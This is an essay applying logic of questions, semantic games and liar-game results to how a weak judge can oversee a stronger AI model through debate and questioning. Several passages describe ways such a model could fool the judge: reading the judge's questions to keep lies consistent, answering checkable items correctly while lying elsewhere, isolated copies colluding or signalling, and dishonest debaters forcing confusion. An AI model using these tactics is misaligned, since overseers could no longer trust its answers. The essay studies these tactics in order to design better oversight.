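After move 2, the judge could legally have asked who typed order 88 or turned to invoice 418, but neither would have helped settle invoice 417. In *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka distinguishes definitory rules, which determine which moves are allowed, from strategic rules, which show which allowed moves are worth making. Someone who knows only how the pieces may move can't really play chess. Hintikka thinks logic textbooks similarly leave out strategy. Given twenty-one premises, the so-called rules of inference show which conclusions someone may draw without making a mistake, but not which one to draw.

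Aristotle's list of fallacies includes "babbling", in which the questioning goes in a circle or never ends. Hintikka treats babbling as bad strategy rather than faulty inference, because a questioner can fail this way even when every step follows the rules.

He also takes from game theory the idea that values belong primarily to whole strategies and only indirectly to single moves. Move 1, for example, is worthless alone but makes move 2 possible. Scoring a judge's questions one at a time could therefore penalize a question that prepares for a good one, or reward a question that sounds sharp but produces nothing useful.

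### The parallel with deduction

Hintikka claims that choosing a good question is much like choosing a good step in a proof. In a proof, using a statement of the form "A or B" usually means working through two cases, and using "something is F" means introducing a made-up name for the unknown thing. The question "Which of A and B is true?" presupposes the first statement, and "What is F?" presupposes the second. Answering the first question removes one of the cases, and answering the second replaces the made-up name with a real one. Hintikka concludes that every non-trivial deductive move has a matching question, and that asking the question is the better move if the source will answer it.

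With Ilpo Halonen and Arto Mutanen, Hintikka later turned this into the Strategy Theorem, which says that the best "which" question to ask is the one whose presupposition would be the best statement to use next in a proof, provided the source can answer. Genot and Gulz explain that this is because the shortest proofs consider the fewest cases and introduce the fewest new names, and answers reduce both. Suppose the judge knows that either the director or the clerk signed order 88, and that the order arrived either by post or by email. The judge should ask who signed, because a proof that the invoice is in order would use the statement about signatures but not the one about delivery.

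The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Hintikka restricts the parallel to what he calls pure discovery, in which the inquirer knows all the answers are true. It also covers only questions whose presuppositions come from what the inquirer has already established. He and his co-authors left open how far it extends to yes-no questions that the inquirer thinks up independently.

Part of the advice still applies when the answerer may lie. The judge can work backwards from the conclusion to find which answers it would depend on, because that is a matter of logic. But the parallel, like erotetic implication, ignores how likely an answer is to be false and whether the judge can check it.

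Even in pure discovery, no mechanical rule finds the best question in every case. For first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there is none, the search may run forever, and no program can always tell in advance which will happen. Genot and Gulz conclude that no general algorithm can solve problems by trying a deduction, asking questions when it fails, and then trying again with a different answer to the main question. This limit applies to methods meant to work for every problem. The invoices and orders are finite in number, so a computer could in principle compare every plan for asking about them. The judge's difficulties there are limited time and not knowing how the answerer will behave.

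### What yes-no questions can do, and what they cost

Another of the model's results, the Yes-No Theorem, is that an inquirer who can establish something by asking questions can also establish it by asking only yes-no questions. This seems to make most kinds of question unnecessary. The proof is to replace each question in a successful inquiry with a yes-no question about the answer it received. For example, "Which order matches invoice 417?" becomes "Does order 88 match invoice 417?" The source answers yes, and the rest of the argument continues as before.

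But the inquirer has to know about order 88 before asking. Hintikka and his co-authors accepted that the replacement works only in hindsight. Yes-no questions can establish the same conclusions as other questions, but they can't replace them in a strategy for finding those conclusions. Socrates seems to manage with little besides yes-no questions because he already knows which premises he wants his listener to grant.

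How much the judge loses by asking only yes-or-no questions depends on whether it can list the possible answers. If the file holds 2,000 orders, the judge can keep halving it ("Is the matching order among the first thousand?") and find the order in eleven questions. That is ten more than if it had asked "Which order?", but either way it can then compare the order with the invoice. But suppose only the clerk signed order 88, and the judge asks why it counts as approved. The answerer might reply that the board approved a standing contract with this supplier in January. A judge who has never heard of standing contracts couldn't have found this by halving a list of possible answers. The open question makes the answerer supply the idea, and the judge can then ask to see the contract.

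Genot and Gulz use Hintikka's favourite Sherlock Holmes story to illustrate the problem. Someone has stolen a racehorse, and its trainer is dead. Inspector Gregory asks the stock questions about whether his suspect, Simpson, had a motive, an opportunity and a possible weapon, and whether he was at the scene. Every answer is yes. Holmes asks about the watchdog. It had barked at Simpson earlier in the evening but stayed quiet during the night, so the thief must have been someone it knew. Gregory also knew that the dog had stayed quiet, but he hadn't thought to ask what that meant.

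Hintikka's term for what Gregory lacked is the range of attention, the set of yes-no questions that an inquirer is considering at a given time. In the early 1980s, he and Merrill Hintikka had also given moves weights, to reflect the limits of memory. A "which" question had one unit of weight for each layer of "all" or "some" in it, and every made-up name added a unit too. On this scale, "Which order matches invoice 417?" has a weight of one and "Which order matches each invoice?" has a weight of two. The later theorems left out the weights and took the range of attention for granted. Genot and Gulz make the range explicit again, because an inquirer can fail even when every necessary answer is available, either by asking questions that the source can't answer or by never thinking of the ones it can.

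A judge can widen its attention by breaking its premises into parts, recombining them with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and asking whether each result is true. This eventually produces every yes-no question that the parts can form, including endlessly many useless ones. The procedure works better if the judge looks for statements that would complete an inference. For example, a judge who knows that order 88 is approved if the director signed it should ask whether she did, and one who knows that she signed should ask whether her signature is enough for approval. Neither version would have led the judge to ask about the standing contract, because the idea appears nowhere in its premises.

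Letting someone else direct the judge's attention reduces the judge's control over the inquiry. Genot and Gulz study this problem in schools, where some teachers want pupils to learn by pursuing their own questions. They argue that a teacher can guarantee that pupils reach the intended content only by controlling the inquiry so closely that the pupils have almost no autonomy. A judge who lets the answerer help choose questions would face the same trade-off, except that a teacher wants the pupils to find the truth and the answerer may not. An open question also gives the answerer some control, since the answerer decides which explanation to mention. The judge can limit that control by following an open question with narrow ones about any documents the reply mentions.

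### What the judge's questions give away

A question also informs the person who hears it. Genot and Jacot (2012), in *How Can Questions Be Informative Before They Are Answered?*, study this in games inspired by Hintikka's model. They find that a yes-no question always carries information about the questioner's strategy, but never about the state of Nature. The question "Did the clerk sign order 88?" doesn't indicate who signed, but it shows that the judge has got as far as order 88 and thinks the signature matters. Other players can use this information to infer what the questioner wants and is likely to do next.

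In Hintikka's game this does no harm, because Nature has no use for the information. In *Question–Answer Games*, Ågotnes, van Benthem and colleagues give each of two players some private information and a goal about who should end up knowing what. For instance, two spies after the same secret might each want to avoid being the only one who doesn't know it. The players ask one question each, at the same time, and must answer truthfully with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A player scores 1 if their goal is met after both answers and 0 otherwise.

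Some goals, such as learning whether something is true, can't be undone by further information. The main result is that if both players have goals of this kind, every possible situation has a pair of questions from which neither player would gain by switching. Each player asks whatever would make the other reveal everything they know. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that a player may not know which question that is. Suppose the answerer has examined only one of two suspicious invoices, 417 or 902, and the judge doesn't know which. By asking "Is 417 bad?", the judge learns everything the answerer knows if it examined 417, but nothing if it examined 902. Speakers don't have this problem, since anyone who wants to be as informative as possible can say all they know. So even an answerer bound to tell the truth has an advantage over the judge, because it knows what there is to ask about.

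The game assumes an obligation to answer truthfully. The paper notes that a player has no reason to give away information that may make them lose. Without that obligation, a strong answerer could use the judge's questions to work out which documents the judge has seen, and keep its story consistent with those. A judge who asks what "countersigned" means reveals that lies about countersignatures are fairly safe. Over many rounds of training, a model could also learn the judge's habits. If the judge only asks about large invoices, the model has no incentive to be careful with small ones. None of these papers discusses AI oversight, and experiments are needed to find out how much a real model would gain in these ways.

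The judge can hide some of this. According to Hintikka, whom Hamami quotes, Aristotle's handbook for the Academy's contests is full of advice on keeping one's opponent in the dark. In the invoice case, the judge could ask for the matching order for all 1,024 invoices before revealing which ones it will compare. The answerer would then have committed to its answers before learning which invoices interest the judge. Choosing the invoices at random also prevents the answerer from learning a pattern over many batches. These precautions work less well in a long exchange, where each question must build on the last answer and so shows where the judge is heading.

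### Withdrawing a doubtful answer

Because sources can be wrong, Hintikka lets the inquirer "bracket" an answer, which means setting it aside temporarily. The inquirer also sets aside any later answers that depend on it, along with the logical consequences of all these answers. If new evidence supports the bracketed answer, the inquirer can reinstate it. Hintikka treats the choice of when to bracket as a matter of strategy, not as part of the game's definition.

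If the judge in the invoice game comes to doubt the answer to move 1, they must also set aside move 2, whose question presupposed that answer, and then the conclusion. Moves 3 and 4 can stay, because they concern who signed order 88, which doesn't depend on whether the order matches the invoice. If the judge then compares the two documents and they match, the judge can restore everything that was set aside. Tracking these dependencies is useful with any source, because it shows how much of the case depends on each answer and therefore which answers most need checking.

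In *The game of Inquiry*, Genot (2009) connects Hintikka's model to belief revision theory, which studies how a rational person should change their beliefs. Some policies for playing the game amount to that theory's three basic operations: adding a belief, giving one up, and adding one while giving up whatever conflicts with it. Genot also extends the game to several sources of answers.

The harder problem is knowing when to use these operations. According to Genot and Gulz, the model's inquirer by default takes answers at face value for as long as possible. The inquirer stops doing this when an answer contradicts what the premises led them to expect, when two sources disagree, or when an action based on an earlier conclusion fails. Some contradictions appear only if the inquirer asks a control question, a question whose answer they could already deduce.

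Control questions can help a judge catch a liar, because they let it test a claim it can't check in full by checking one of the claim's consequences. Suppose the answerer claims that the director signed every order in March, and the judge doesn't have time to check them all. If order 88 dates from March, the claim implies that the director signed it. The judge can ask the answerer whether the director did, and then open the order. If the clerk signed it instead, the general claim is false. Hintikka notes that a good trial lawyer has to be able to predict a witness's answers, and that the fully predictable ones are those that follow from what the witness has already said.

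In *Towards Paraconsistent Inquiry*, Başkent (2016) objects that people inquire because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell which replies to bracket. A child whose parents give a false answer, by mistake or on purpose, will normally accept it. Başkent thinks bracketing suits a lawyer who already has the relevant background and wants a confession, but not someone trying to find something out. A weak judge is usually more like the child than the lawyer.

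Başkent instead keeps contradictory answers and reasons with them. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so an inquirer who accepted both "the director signed" and "the director did not sign" could derive anything. Başkent uses a paraconsistent logic, in which this doesn't happen, and argues that a contradiction can be informative, for instance because it may be part of a strategy of lying. A judge should therefore remember that an answerer contradicted itself, even after working out which statement was true. But the paper's formal results assume that the source tells the truth, so they offer no guarantee when the source lies.

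The objection is partly right. An inquirer who withdraws answers only when something conflicts will keep the answers of a liar whose story is consistent. A liar could also exploit bracketing. If an honest second source has said that the clerk signed, the liar only has to contradict it, and a judge who can't tell which source is honest may set aside the true answer.

Comparing sources helps only if they don't make the same errors. If two independent sources each wrongly answer yes one time in five, both will do so one time in twenty-five. If the second source just copies the first, including its false answers, both will wrongly answer yes one time in five, and their agreement adds no evidence.

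It works better to reverse the default, so that the judge brackets every answer from the start and releases each one only after checking it, as with the hypothetical moves in Wiśniewski's scenarios. To decide where to look, Hintikka suggests asking how a given answer could be false. The answer "the director signed" could be false because the clerk signed in her name, so the judge should compare signatures and not just read them. But the answers the judge can't check stay bracketed, and those may be the ones for which it needed a stronger model.

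To release any of those, the judge needs some other reason to trust the source. Mutanen says that judging whether information is reliable takes empirical knowledge of its source and is not a logical task. Scientists get this knowledge by testing their instruments, which work the same way whether or not someone is testing them. A model that can tell which answers the judge is able to check could get all of those right and lie about the rest. It would then pass every check, and the judge would trust it more each time.

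## Game-theoretic semantics and the challenge that fits each kind of claim

In Hintikka's inquiry game, the inquirer questions a source with no stake in the outcome. Hintikka's semantic games add an opponent, the challenger, who attacks a sentence the defender upholds. These semantic games are useful to a judge because the form of a claim determines what kind of challenge can refute it.

### The rules of the game

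The players replace the sentence with smaller and smaller parts. The wording at each stage determines who chooses:

- For "A or B", the defender picks one of the two, and play continues with that one.
- For "A and B", the challenger picks.
- For "some x is F", the defender names an object and has to uphold that it is F.
- For "every x is F", the challenger names the object.
- For "not A", the players swap roles and continue with A.

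When none of these words is left, the players have reached a claim about particular things, such as "order 88 matches invoice 417". Whoever is then the defender wins if it is true, and the other player wins if it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, C. S. Peirce had already explained "every" and "some" by who chooses the object, for example in a lecture of 1898. Hintikka extended the idea to "and" and "or" and added the swap of roles for "not".

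A winning strategy is a set of instructions that makes a player win whatever the opponent does. For any sentence of first-order logic, the defender has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true. If it is false, the challenger has one. One of them must have a winning strategy because the game can be worked out backward from its last choice. If the player who makes that choice has a winning option, that player wins from there, and otherwise the opponent does. The same test applies to each earlier choice, back to the first move.

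So every false claim of this kind has a line of attack that defeats it, however cleverly the defender replies.

### Playing out the invoice report

The report that every invoice has a matching, approved order has the form

∀x ∃y (M(x, y) ∧ A(y)),

where ∀ means "every", ∃ means "some", M(x, y) means that order y matches invoice x, and A(y) means that someone approved order y. Suppose the file holds 2,000 orders. The challenger names invoice 417 and the defender names order 88. That leaves "order 88 matches invoice 417 and someone approved order 88". The challenger picks the half it thinks is false, say the approval, and the judge opens order 88 to look for one. The judge has checked one fact, although the report concerns more than two million possible pairs of invoice and order.

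If the report is correct, a list that gives a matching, approved order for each invoice is a winning strategy for the defender. If invoice 417 has no such order, the challenger wins by naming that invoice, waiting for the defender to produce an order, and attacking whichever claim is false, that the order matches or that it was approved.

In a semantic game the players only make choices, so the judge doesn't have to believe anything they say. The Golden Path Theorem, by contrast, leads to the truth only if the answers are true. But the judge must get the last check right, and being right on average isn't enough. Suppose no order matches invoice 417, but the judge wrongly sees a match in one comparison in a thousand. About two of the 2,000 orders would then pass, and a defender who knows the judge's weaknesses could name one of them.

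The rule for "not" helps with claims that something doesn't exist. Suppose the model claims that no order covers two invoices. The players swap roles, so the challenger has to name an order and two invoices, say order 88 with invoices 417 and 902. The model chooses one of the two matches to dispute, and the judge compares that invoice with the order. Asking the model to prove that no such order exists would be a poor challenge, because the model would have to go through the whole file.

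General claims often come with conditions. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), a paper on refuting incorrect solutions, defines a counterexample as an input that meets the conditions and still makes the proposition false. If the model claims that the director signed every order above $10,000, an unsigned order for $9,000 is not a counterexample. In the semantic game, "if A, then B" amounts to "not A, or B", so the defender can answer a challenge by arguing that the order was not above $10,000.

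### Lorenzen's challenges and defences

Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed another game, known as dialogical logic, in which the players make statements and ask each other to justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives these rules for each form of claim:

| Claim | Proper challenge | Proper defence | Who has the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A, or ask for B | State the part requested | Challenger |
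| A or B | Ask which one | State A, or state B | Defender |
| If A, then B | State A | State B | Neither |
| Not A | State A | None, but the defender may attack A | Neither |
| Every x is F | Name an object and ask about it | State that this object is F | Challenger |
| Some x is F | Ask for an example | Name an object and state that it is F | Defender |

A judge can go wrong by letting the wrong player choose the example. If the judge asks for an invoice to support "every invoice has a matching order", the model can choose one that has a matching order, even if others don't. The judge is the challenger here and should pick the invoice. The judge makes the opposite mistake by responding to "some order matches invoice 417" with a question about whether order 12 matches. Even if it doesn't, the claim isn't refuted, because the model is the defender and gets to choose the order.

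Hintikka's games end with a check of the facts. In Lorenzen's games, the defender may state a particular fact only if the challenger has already stated it, and a player with no moves left loses. For example, the defender might claim, "If order 88 matches and someone approved it, then order 88 matches." The challenger attacks by stating the if-clause. The defender asks for its first half, and the challenger has to state that order 88 matches. The defender then repeats this and wins, without anyone having checked whether order 88 matches.

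The defender can't win this way with "every invoice has a matching order". The challenger picks invoice 417 and asks for its matching order, but the defender may not say that order 88 matches, because the challenger hasn't already said so. The defender loses even if the report is correct. A winning strategy for the defender in Lorenzen's game shows that a claim is valid, meaning true whatever the file contains, while in Hintikka's game it shows that the claim is true of this particular file.

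A judge may need both tests. In one version of the dialogue, the challenger concedes some statements at the start. If these are the premises the judge accepts, the dialogue tests whether the model's conclusion follows from them, and semantic games can test whether the premises are true.

The rules about timing matter too. In Hintikka's game, the defender of "someone approved order 88 or no one did" wins by picking the true half. In Lorenzen's original game, the defender has to start with "no one did", because the defender can say "someone did" only after the challenger has. The challenger then replies that someone did. The defender could now switch to that half, but the rules don't allow a second answer to the earlier challenge, so the defender loses. The rules for classical logic do allow it, so the defender wins. A debate protocol must likewise specify whether an answerer may revise an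 answer after hearing the next challenge.

At the start of the dialogue, the challenger and then the defender each choose a limit on how often they may challenge the same statement. These limits guarantee that the dialogue ends. A similar limit might help AI debate, where Barnes and colleagues worry that a dishonest debater could force a draw by causing delay and confusion.

### How AI debate resembles a semantic game

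Irving and colleagues write an AI debate as the formula

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where *q* is the question, each *x* is a debater's statement and H is the judge's verdict. One debater chooses the statements marked ∃ and the other chooses those marked ∀. As in a semantic game, two opposed players take turns to choose, and the judge checks only what is left at the end.

This comparison suggests that a judge needs a second model, as an opponent, when a claim is about every case and there are more cases than the judge can check. The judge can check a claim about a particular fact directly, and if the claim is that something exists, one model can supply the example, even in a consultancy. "Every step of this calculation is correct" is a claim that calls for an opponent, which in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) attacks it by naming the step it says is wrong.

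Semantic games have also been compared to debates between people. *Dialetheism, Game Theoretic Semantics, and Paraconsistent Team Semantics* (2012) describes the games as debates between a proponent and an opponent. Northeastern University's *Formal Two-Party Debates* matches each term in semantic games to one in debates and adds a rule for debaters who agree. If both think the claim is true, one has to play devil's advocate. That player can gain a point by catching the other in a mistake, but can't lose one. The computer scientist Karl Lieberherr, in Northeastern University's *Side-Choosing Games for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), describes such debates in classrooms and lists using AI to assist the players as future work. The rule would suit two copies of a model that both rate the invoice report as true, since it rewards finding errors without penalizing the copy that has to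 attack a true claim.

Language models play related dialogue games in some recent work. In *Elenchus* (2026), a language model challenges a human's position by pointing out conflicts within it, and the human decides whether each conflict is real. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a debater wins when the opponent concedes or withdraws its original claim, so a debater could win with a false claim.

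None of these works uses semantic games to explain how a weak judge could supervise a stronger model, and Irving and colleagues draw their analogy with complexity theory. The comparison here is based on similarities between the rules, and it is imperfect. The winner of a semantic game depends on the facts, but the winner of a debate depends on the judge's opinion. Debaters also write free text, and their protocols don't always give each choice to the same player as Hintikka's rules do. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, for example, the debaters argue in detail about only one of the disputed objections, and the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one as a precaution. An honest debater who makes one good objection and one weak one may then have to defend the weak one, while Hintikka's challenger would pursue the good one.

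The likeness between logical games and AI debate answers an old question about what the players in logical games are trying to do. Hintikka cast the defender as oneself, searching for an object, and the challenger as hostile Nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on games finds this unconvincing, partly because Nature's motives are irrelevant. In AI debate, the players are models that developers train to win.

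### True-or-false games

Computer scientists study the difficulty of such games with quantified Boolean formulas, in which every choice is between true and false. In ∀x ∃y (x = y), the challenger sets *x* and the defender sets *y* to the same value, so the formula is true. In ∃y ∀x (x = y), the defender has to go first and the formula is false.

Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. *Toward a General Theory of Motion Planning Complexity* (2018) notes that the problem is just as hard when "some" and "every" strictly alternate. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. If the challenger makes 20 true-or-false choices, the defender's full plan has to cover 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of challenges. The invoice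 report is much easier because it has only one "every" and one "some", so a computer could check every pair.

Training doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS*, Xu and Lieberherr (2021) trained a system to play these games against itself, using the algorithm behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. It learned to solve the formulas correctly, but only up to a limited size. Irving and colleagues' theorem about debate also involves PSPACE, and it assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

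### Choosing without seeing the other player's move

In the games so far, both players can see every earlier move. Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu created independence-friendly logic for games in which a player has to ignore some of them. The notation (∃y/∀x) means "there is a *y* that does not depend on *x*". Take the sentence

(∀x)(∃y/∀x)(x = y),

with 0 and 1 as the only objects. The challenger picks a number, and the defender wins by picking the same one without seeing it. The defender has no winning strategy, because any fixed choice loses to the other number. Nor does the challenger, whose choice loses whenever the defender happens to match it. By the standard of the game, the sentence is neither true nor false.

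Hiding a move helps in oversight because an evasive debater can change its story to suit the challenge. One example from Barnes and colleagues is an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase for the ice and air together would, but none occurs.

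No single reading of "the iceberg" supports both steps of the argument. If the debater chose a reading first, the challenger could attack the step that fails under it, and the order of play would be "some reading, every step". But a debater who hears the attack first can choose whichever reading saves that step, which makes the order "every step, some reading". Questioning an isolated copy of the debater restores the first order, because the copy has to say what "the iceberg" means before it knows which step is under attack. Barnes and colleagues don't use independence-friendly logic, but they give much the same reason for questioning a copy, which is that the debater has to commit itself in advance.

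The isolation must be complete. In (∀x)(∃z)(∃y/x)(x = y), only the defender's second choice, *y*, must be made without knowing *x*. The defender can still win by setting *z* equal to *x* and then *y* equal to *z*. Logicians call this signalling, and bridge partners do it too when they pass information through the cards they play. If a copy can read anything that the debater writes later, even on a harmless subject, the debater might use that text to pass on the right answer.

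Isolation also doesn't prevent copies from following a shared plan. In (∃x)(∃y/x)(x = y), the defender has to match its own earlier choice without seeing it, and does so by always choosing 0. In *Cooperation in games and epistemic readings of Independence-Friendly sentences*, Barbero objects to the common view that this logic describes players who don't know each other's moves, and distinguishes being independent of a player's actions from being independent of its strategy. Isolated copies of one model can't see each other's actions, but they may tell the same lie without communicating because they have the same training.

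Even so, a shared plan has to work for every pair of questions. Suppose a model claims that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but four of the regions all border one another. If one copy is asked about two of these regions together, it can always name two different colours. Isolated copies have to choose a colour for each region in advance. With only three colours, two of the four regions must share one, and the challenger can expose the lie by asking each copy about a different one of those two. If the copies use different lists, the challenger can expose that by asking both about the same region.

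Dependency-quantified Boolean formulas describe games like this by listing, for each of the defender's choices, the challenger's choices that it may depend on. Peterson, Reif and Azhar introduced these formulas to model games of imperfect information, according to *Complete Problems of Propositional Logic for the Exponential Hierarchy* (Lück, 2016). Deciding whether such a formula is true is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

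To evaluate an ordinary quantified formula, a computer can explore one branch of the game at a time and reuse its memory. With restricted dependencies, the branches constrain one another, because a copy must give a region the same colour whatever question the other copy receives. A solution is therefore a table of answers that may be exponentially long. *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (Chew, Janota and colleagues, 2026) notes that the simple two-player game no longer applies in general. *Reducing NEXP-complete problems to DQBF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn three-colouring problems into these formulas, even for maps so large that only a compact description is available. In theory, questioning isolated copies extends AI debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

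### Knowing what to ask but not which invoice

The theory requires the challenger to name an invoice but doesn't specify which one. If invoice 417 is the only bad one, the challenger's winning strategy starts with naming it, and a competent defender can answer any other choice. That strategy exists even if the challenger can't find it. A defender's win in one exchange is therefore weak evidence for the report unless the judge has reason to think the challenger searched well. A strong challenger could search the whole file of invoices, but for other claims, an exhaustive search may be impossible for any player.

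Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about whether any string of zeros and ones has a certain property. The honest debater has an argument that one does, but can't produce the string. The dishonest debater claims that no string beginning with 0 has the property and no string beginning with 1 has it. This is an "and" claim, so the honest debater may choose which half to attack, but doesn't know which half is false. The same thing happens at the next digit. If only one string has the property and it is 20 digits long, an honest debater who guesses each time has about one chance in a million of reaching it. The dishonest debater will almost certainly win, even though the honest debater makes the right kind of challenge every time.

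A researcher called Beth ran into a similar problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Beth believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But according to an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, the water would squirt farther from one pipe. The honest side was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. A challenger may therefore know that a claim is false and still be unable to find the step to attack.

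For some true sentences, no computer program could play the defender's winning strategy. One example is "every program either stops after some number of steps or never stops". When the challenger names a program, the defender must pick which half is true of it. A program that always picked correctly would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The judge's final check is still simple in principle, because it only requires running the named program for a stated number of steps.

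### Claims without a clear logical form

The challenger must also know the claim's form, and ordinary sentences can be ambiguous. "A director approved every order" could mean that one director approved them all. In that case, the defender names the director and the challenger then names an order. It could also mean that each order had some director's approval, in which case the challenger names the order first. If two directors each approved a different half of the orders, the claim is false on the first reading and true on the second.

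*FOL-Proof* (2026), which checks language models' translations of sentences into logic, allows each sentence to have several acceptable readings. A certified translation matches at least one of them, but not necessarily the one the speaker intended. The judge can ask the model to choose a reading before anyone challenges the claim, but this won't remove every ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining a concept precisely may take more text than the judge has time to read. The judge can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters are sometimes ambiguous too.

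Some other everyday words have workable rules. To defend "most of the invoices have a matching order", the model could list at least 513 of the 1,024 and let the challenger pick one from the list. "This supplier is reliable" is harder because the players must agree on what counts as reliable, such as no late deliveries in the past year, before they can reduce the claim to a fact the judge can check. If the judge leaves that definition to the model, the model can choose one that makes its claim easy to defend.

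## Formal models of an answerer who may lie

A judge who knows which challenge a claim calls for must still decide how far to believe the reply. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. An AI model's answers are cheap talk unless the judge can check them or something else makes lying risky.

### When answers carry no information

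*Quality and Quantity of Information Exchange* (Van Rooy, 2003) uses signalling games to study how much a questioner can learn from someone with different goals. In these games, a sender who knows the true state sends a message, and a receiver who sees only the message chooses an action. Both players' payoffs depend on the state and the action, but not on the message.

In the invoice case, the judge wants to accept a correct report and reject a wrong one, while the model gains from acceptance either way. A model with a wrong report will therefore say yes too, so the judge learns nothing from a yes. A longer explanation or a stated confidence of 99 per cent doesn't help, because a model with a wrong report can give either one too. With two states and two actions, free messages can carry information only if the sender wants the receiver to choose correctly in both states. Even then, the players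 can get stuck in an equilibrium (a pattern that neither player gains by leaving) where the sender always says the same thing and the receiver ignores it.

The judge and the model may share some interests and not others. Suppose the judge also needs to know whether the invoices are in euros or dollars, and a mistake about this would hurt the model as much as the judge. The model's answer about the currency is then credible, although its answer about the report isn't. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982 that the closer two parties' interests are, the finer the information that free messages can carry. Van Rooy concludes that it makes little sense to ask for finer distinctions than the parties' shared interests support.

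A ban on false statements wouldn't fully protect the judge either. In a version of one of van Rooy's examples, the judge must decide whether to pay an order that A, B or C approved, each with equal probability. The judge gains 3 by paying if B approved it and loses 2 otherwise. Without asking anything, the judge would expect to lose a third of a unit by paying, so it refuses. The answerer, who wants the payment, truthfully says "A or B" if A approved the order, "B or C" if C did, and "B" if B did. A judge who takes "A or B" at face value gives B an even chance, expects to gain half a unit, and pays. The same happens with "B or C". So the judge always pays, and loses in two cases out of three. Insisting on a single name would prevent this, but an answerer willing to lie could still name B falsely.

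### Finding a bad invoice despite one lie

The Rényi-Ulam game makes answers informative again by limiting how often the answerer may lie. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam invented it independently, both thinking of messages sent over noisy lines. One player thinks of a number and the other has to find it with yes-no questions, although some answers may be false. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2008) gives a short solution for the case of a single lie. For a number up to a million, the questioner needs 20 questions if every answer is true and 25 if one may be false.

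Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 invoices is bad. Ten truthful answers find it by repeated halving. Now let the answerer lie at most once in *q* answers. For any given bad invoice, the answerer can tell the truth throughout or lie at any one of the *q* questions, which makes *q* + 1 possible sequences of answers. Two invoices can't share a sequence, because a judge who heard it couldn't tell which of them was bad. There are only 2^*q* sequences of yes and no, so the judge needs

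2^*q* ≥ 1,024 (*q* + 1).

Thirteen questions are too few, since 2¹³ is 8,192 and the right-hand side is 14,336. With fourteen, the left-hand side is 16,384 and the right-hand side is 15,360.

This shows that the judge needs at least 14 questions, and Osthus and Watkinson's strategy shows that 14 are enough. The judge numbers the invoices from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits, so that 417 becomes 0110100001. The judge first asks, for each digit, whether it is a 1. If the correct invoice is 417 and the answerer lies about the third digit, the answers spell 0100100001, which is 289. The judge doesn't know whether there has been a lie, but only eleven invoices are still possible: 289, which fits all the answers, and the ten whose numbers differ from it in one digit.

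The judge next asks whether the bad invoice is 289 or one of four others from the ten. If the answer is no, those four are ruled out, because each now conflicts with two answers. The remaining seven each conflict with one, so the answerer has no lie left, and three truthful answers are enough to choose among them. If the answer is yes, the other six are ruled out, and three more questions are again enough. A judge who instead asked each of the ten questions twice, and a third time after a disagreement, might need 21 questions in all.

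The judge can sometimes fix the questions in advance. The website Theorem of the Day gives a seven-question method that finds a number from 0 to 15 despite one lie and shows which answer was false.

If the judge knows the maximum number of lies, correcting each further lie takes fairly few extra questions. *The Entropy of Lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where some candidates are more likely than others. If μ(x) is the probability of candidate x and the answerer may lie *k* times, the best strategy takes roughly H(μ) + *k* H₂(μ) questions. Here H(μ) is the entropy, the average of log(1/μ(x)), and H₂(μ) is the average of log log(1/μ(x)), with logarithms to base 2. For 1,024 equally likely invoices, that is about 10 + 3.3*k* questions. A judge with good reason to suspect a few of the invoices needs fewer questions overall and fewer extra questions per lie.

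### When a share of the answers may be false

In a long exchange, it may be more natural to limit the share of answers that are false. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that the largest share a questioner can tolerate depends on the rules:

| Rule for the answerer | The questioner can win quickly if the share is |
|---|---|
| The share of false answers may not exceed the limit at any point | below 1/2 |
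| Only the final share counts, and the answerer hears the questions one at a time | below 1/3 |
| Only the final share counts, and the answerer sees all the questions first | below 1/4 |

"Quickly" means that the number of questions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates. Above the threshold, no number of questions guarantees finding the answer unless there are very few candidates.

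*On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) gives a method that shows where the one-third limit comes from. Suppose an earlier answer placed the bad invoice in a certain block. The judge asks whether it is in the left half of the block and, after a no, whether it is in the right half. A second no contradicts the earlier answer, so at least one of the three answers must be false. The judge discards all three and goes back to the larger block. If fewer than a third of the answers are false, the answerer reaches the limit on lies while the judge still has questions left. With a limit of one quarter, 84 questions are enough for 1,024 invoices, even if 21 of the answers are false. Hintikka's model also lets the questioner withdraw doubtful answers, but the cap on lies adds a guarantee that the judge will find the invoice.

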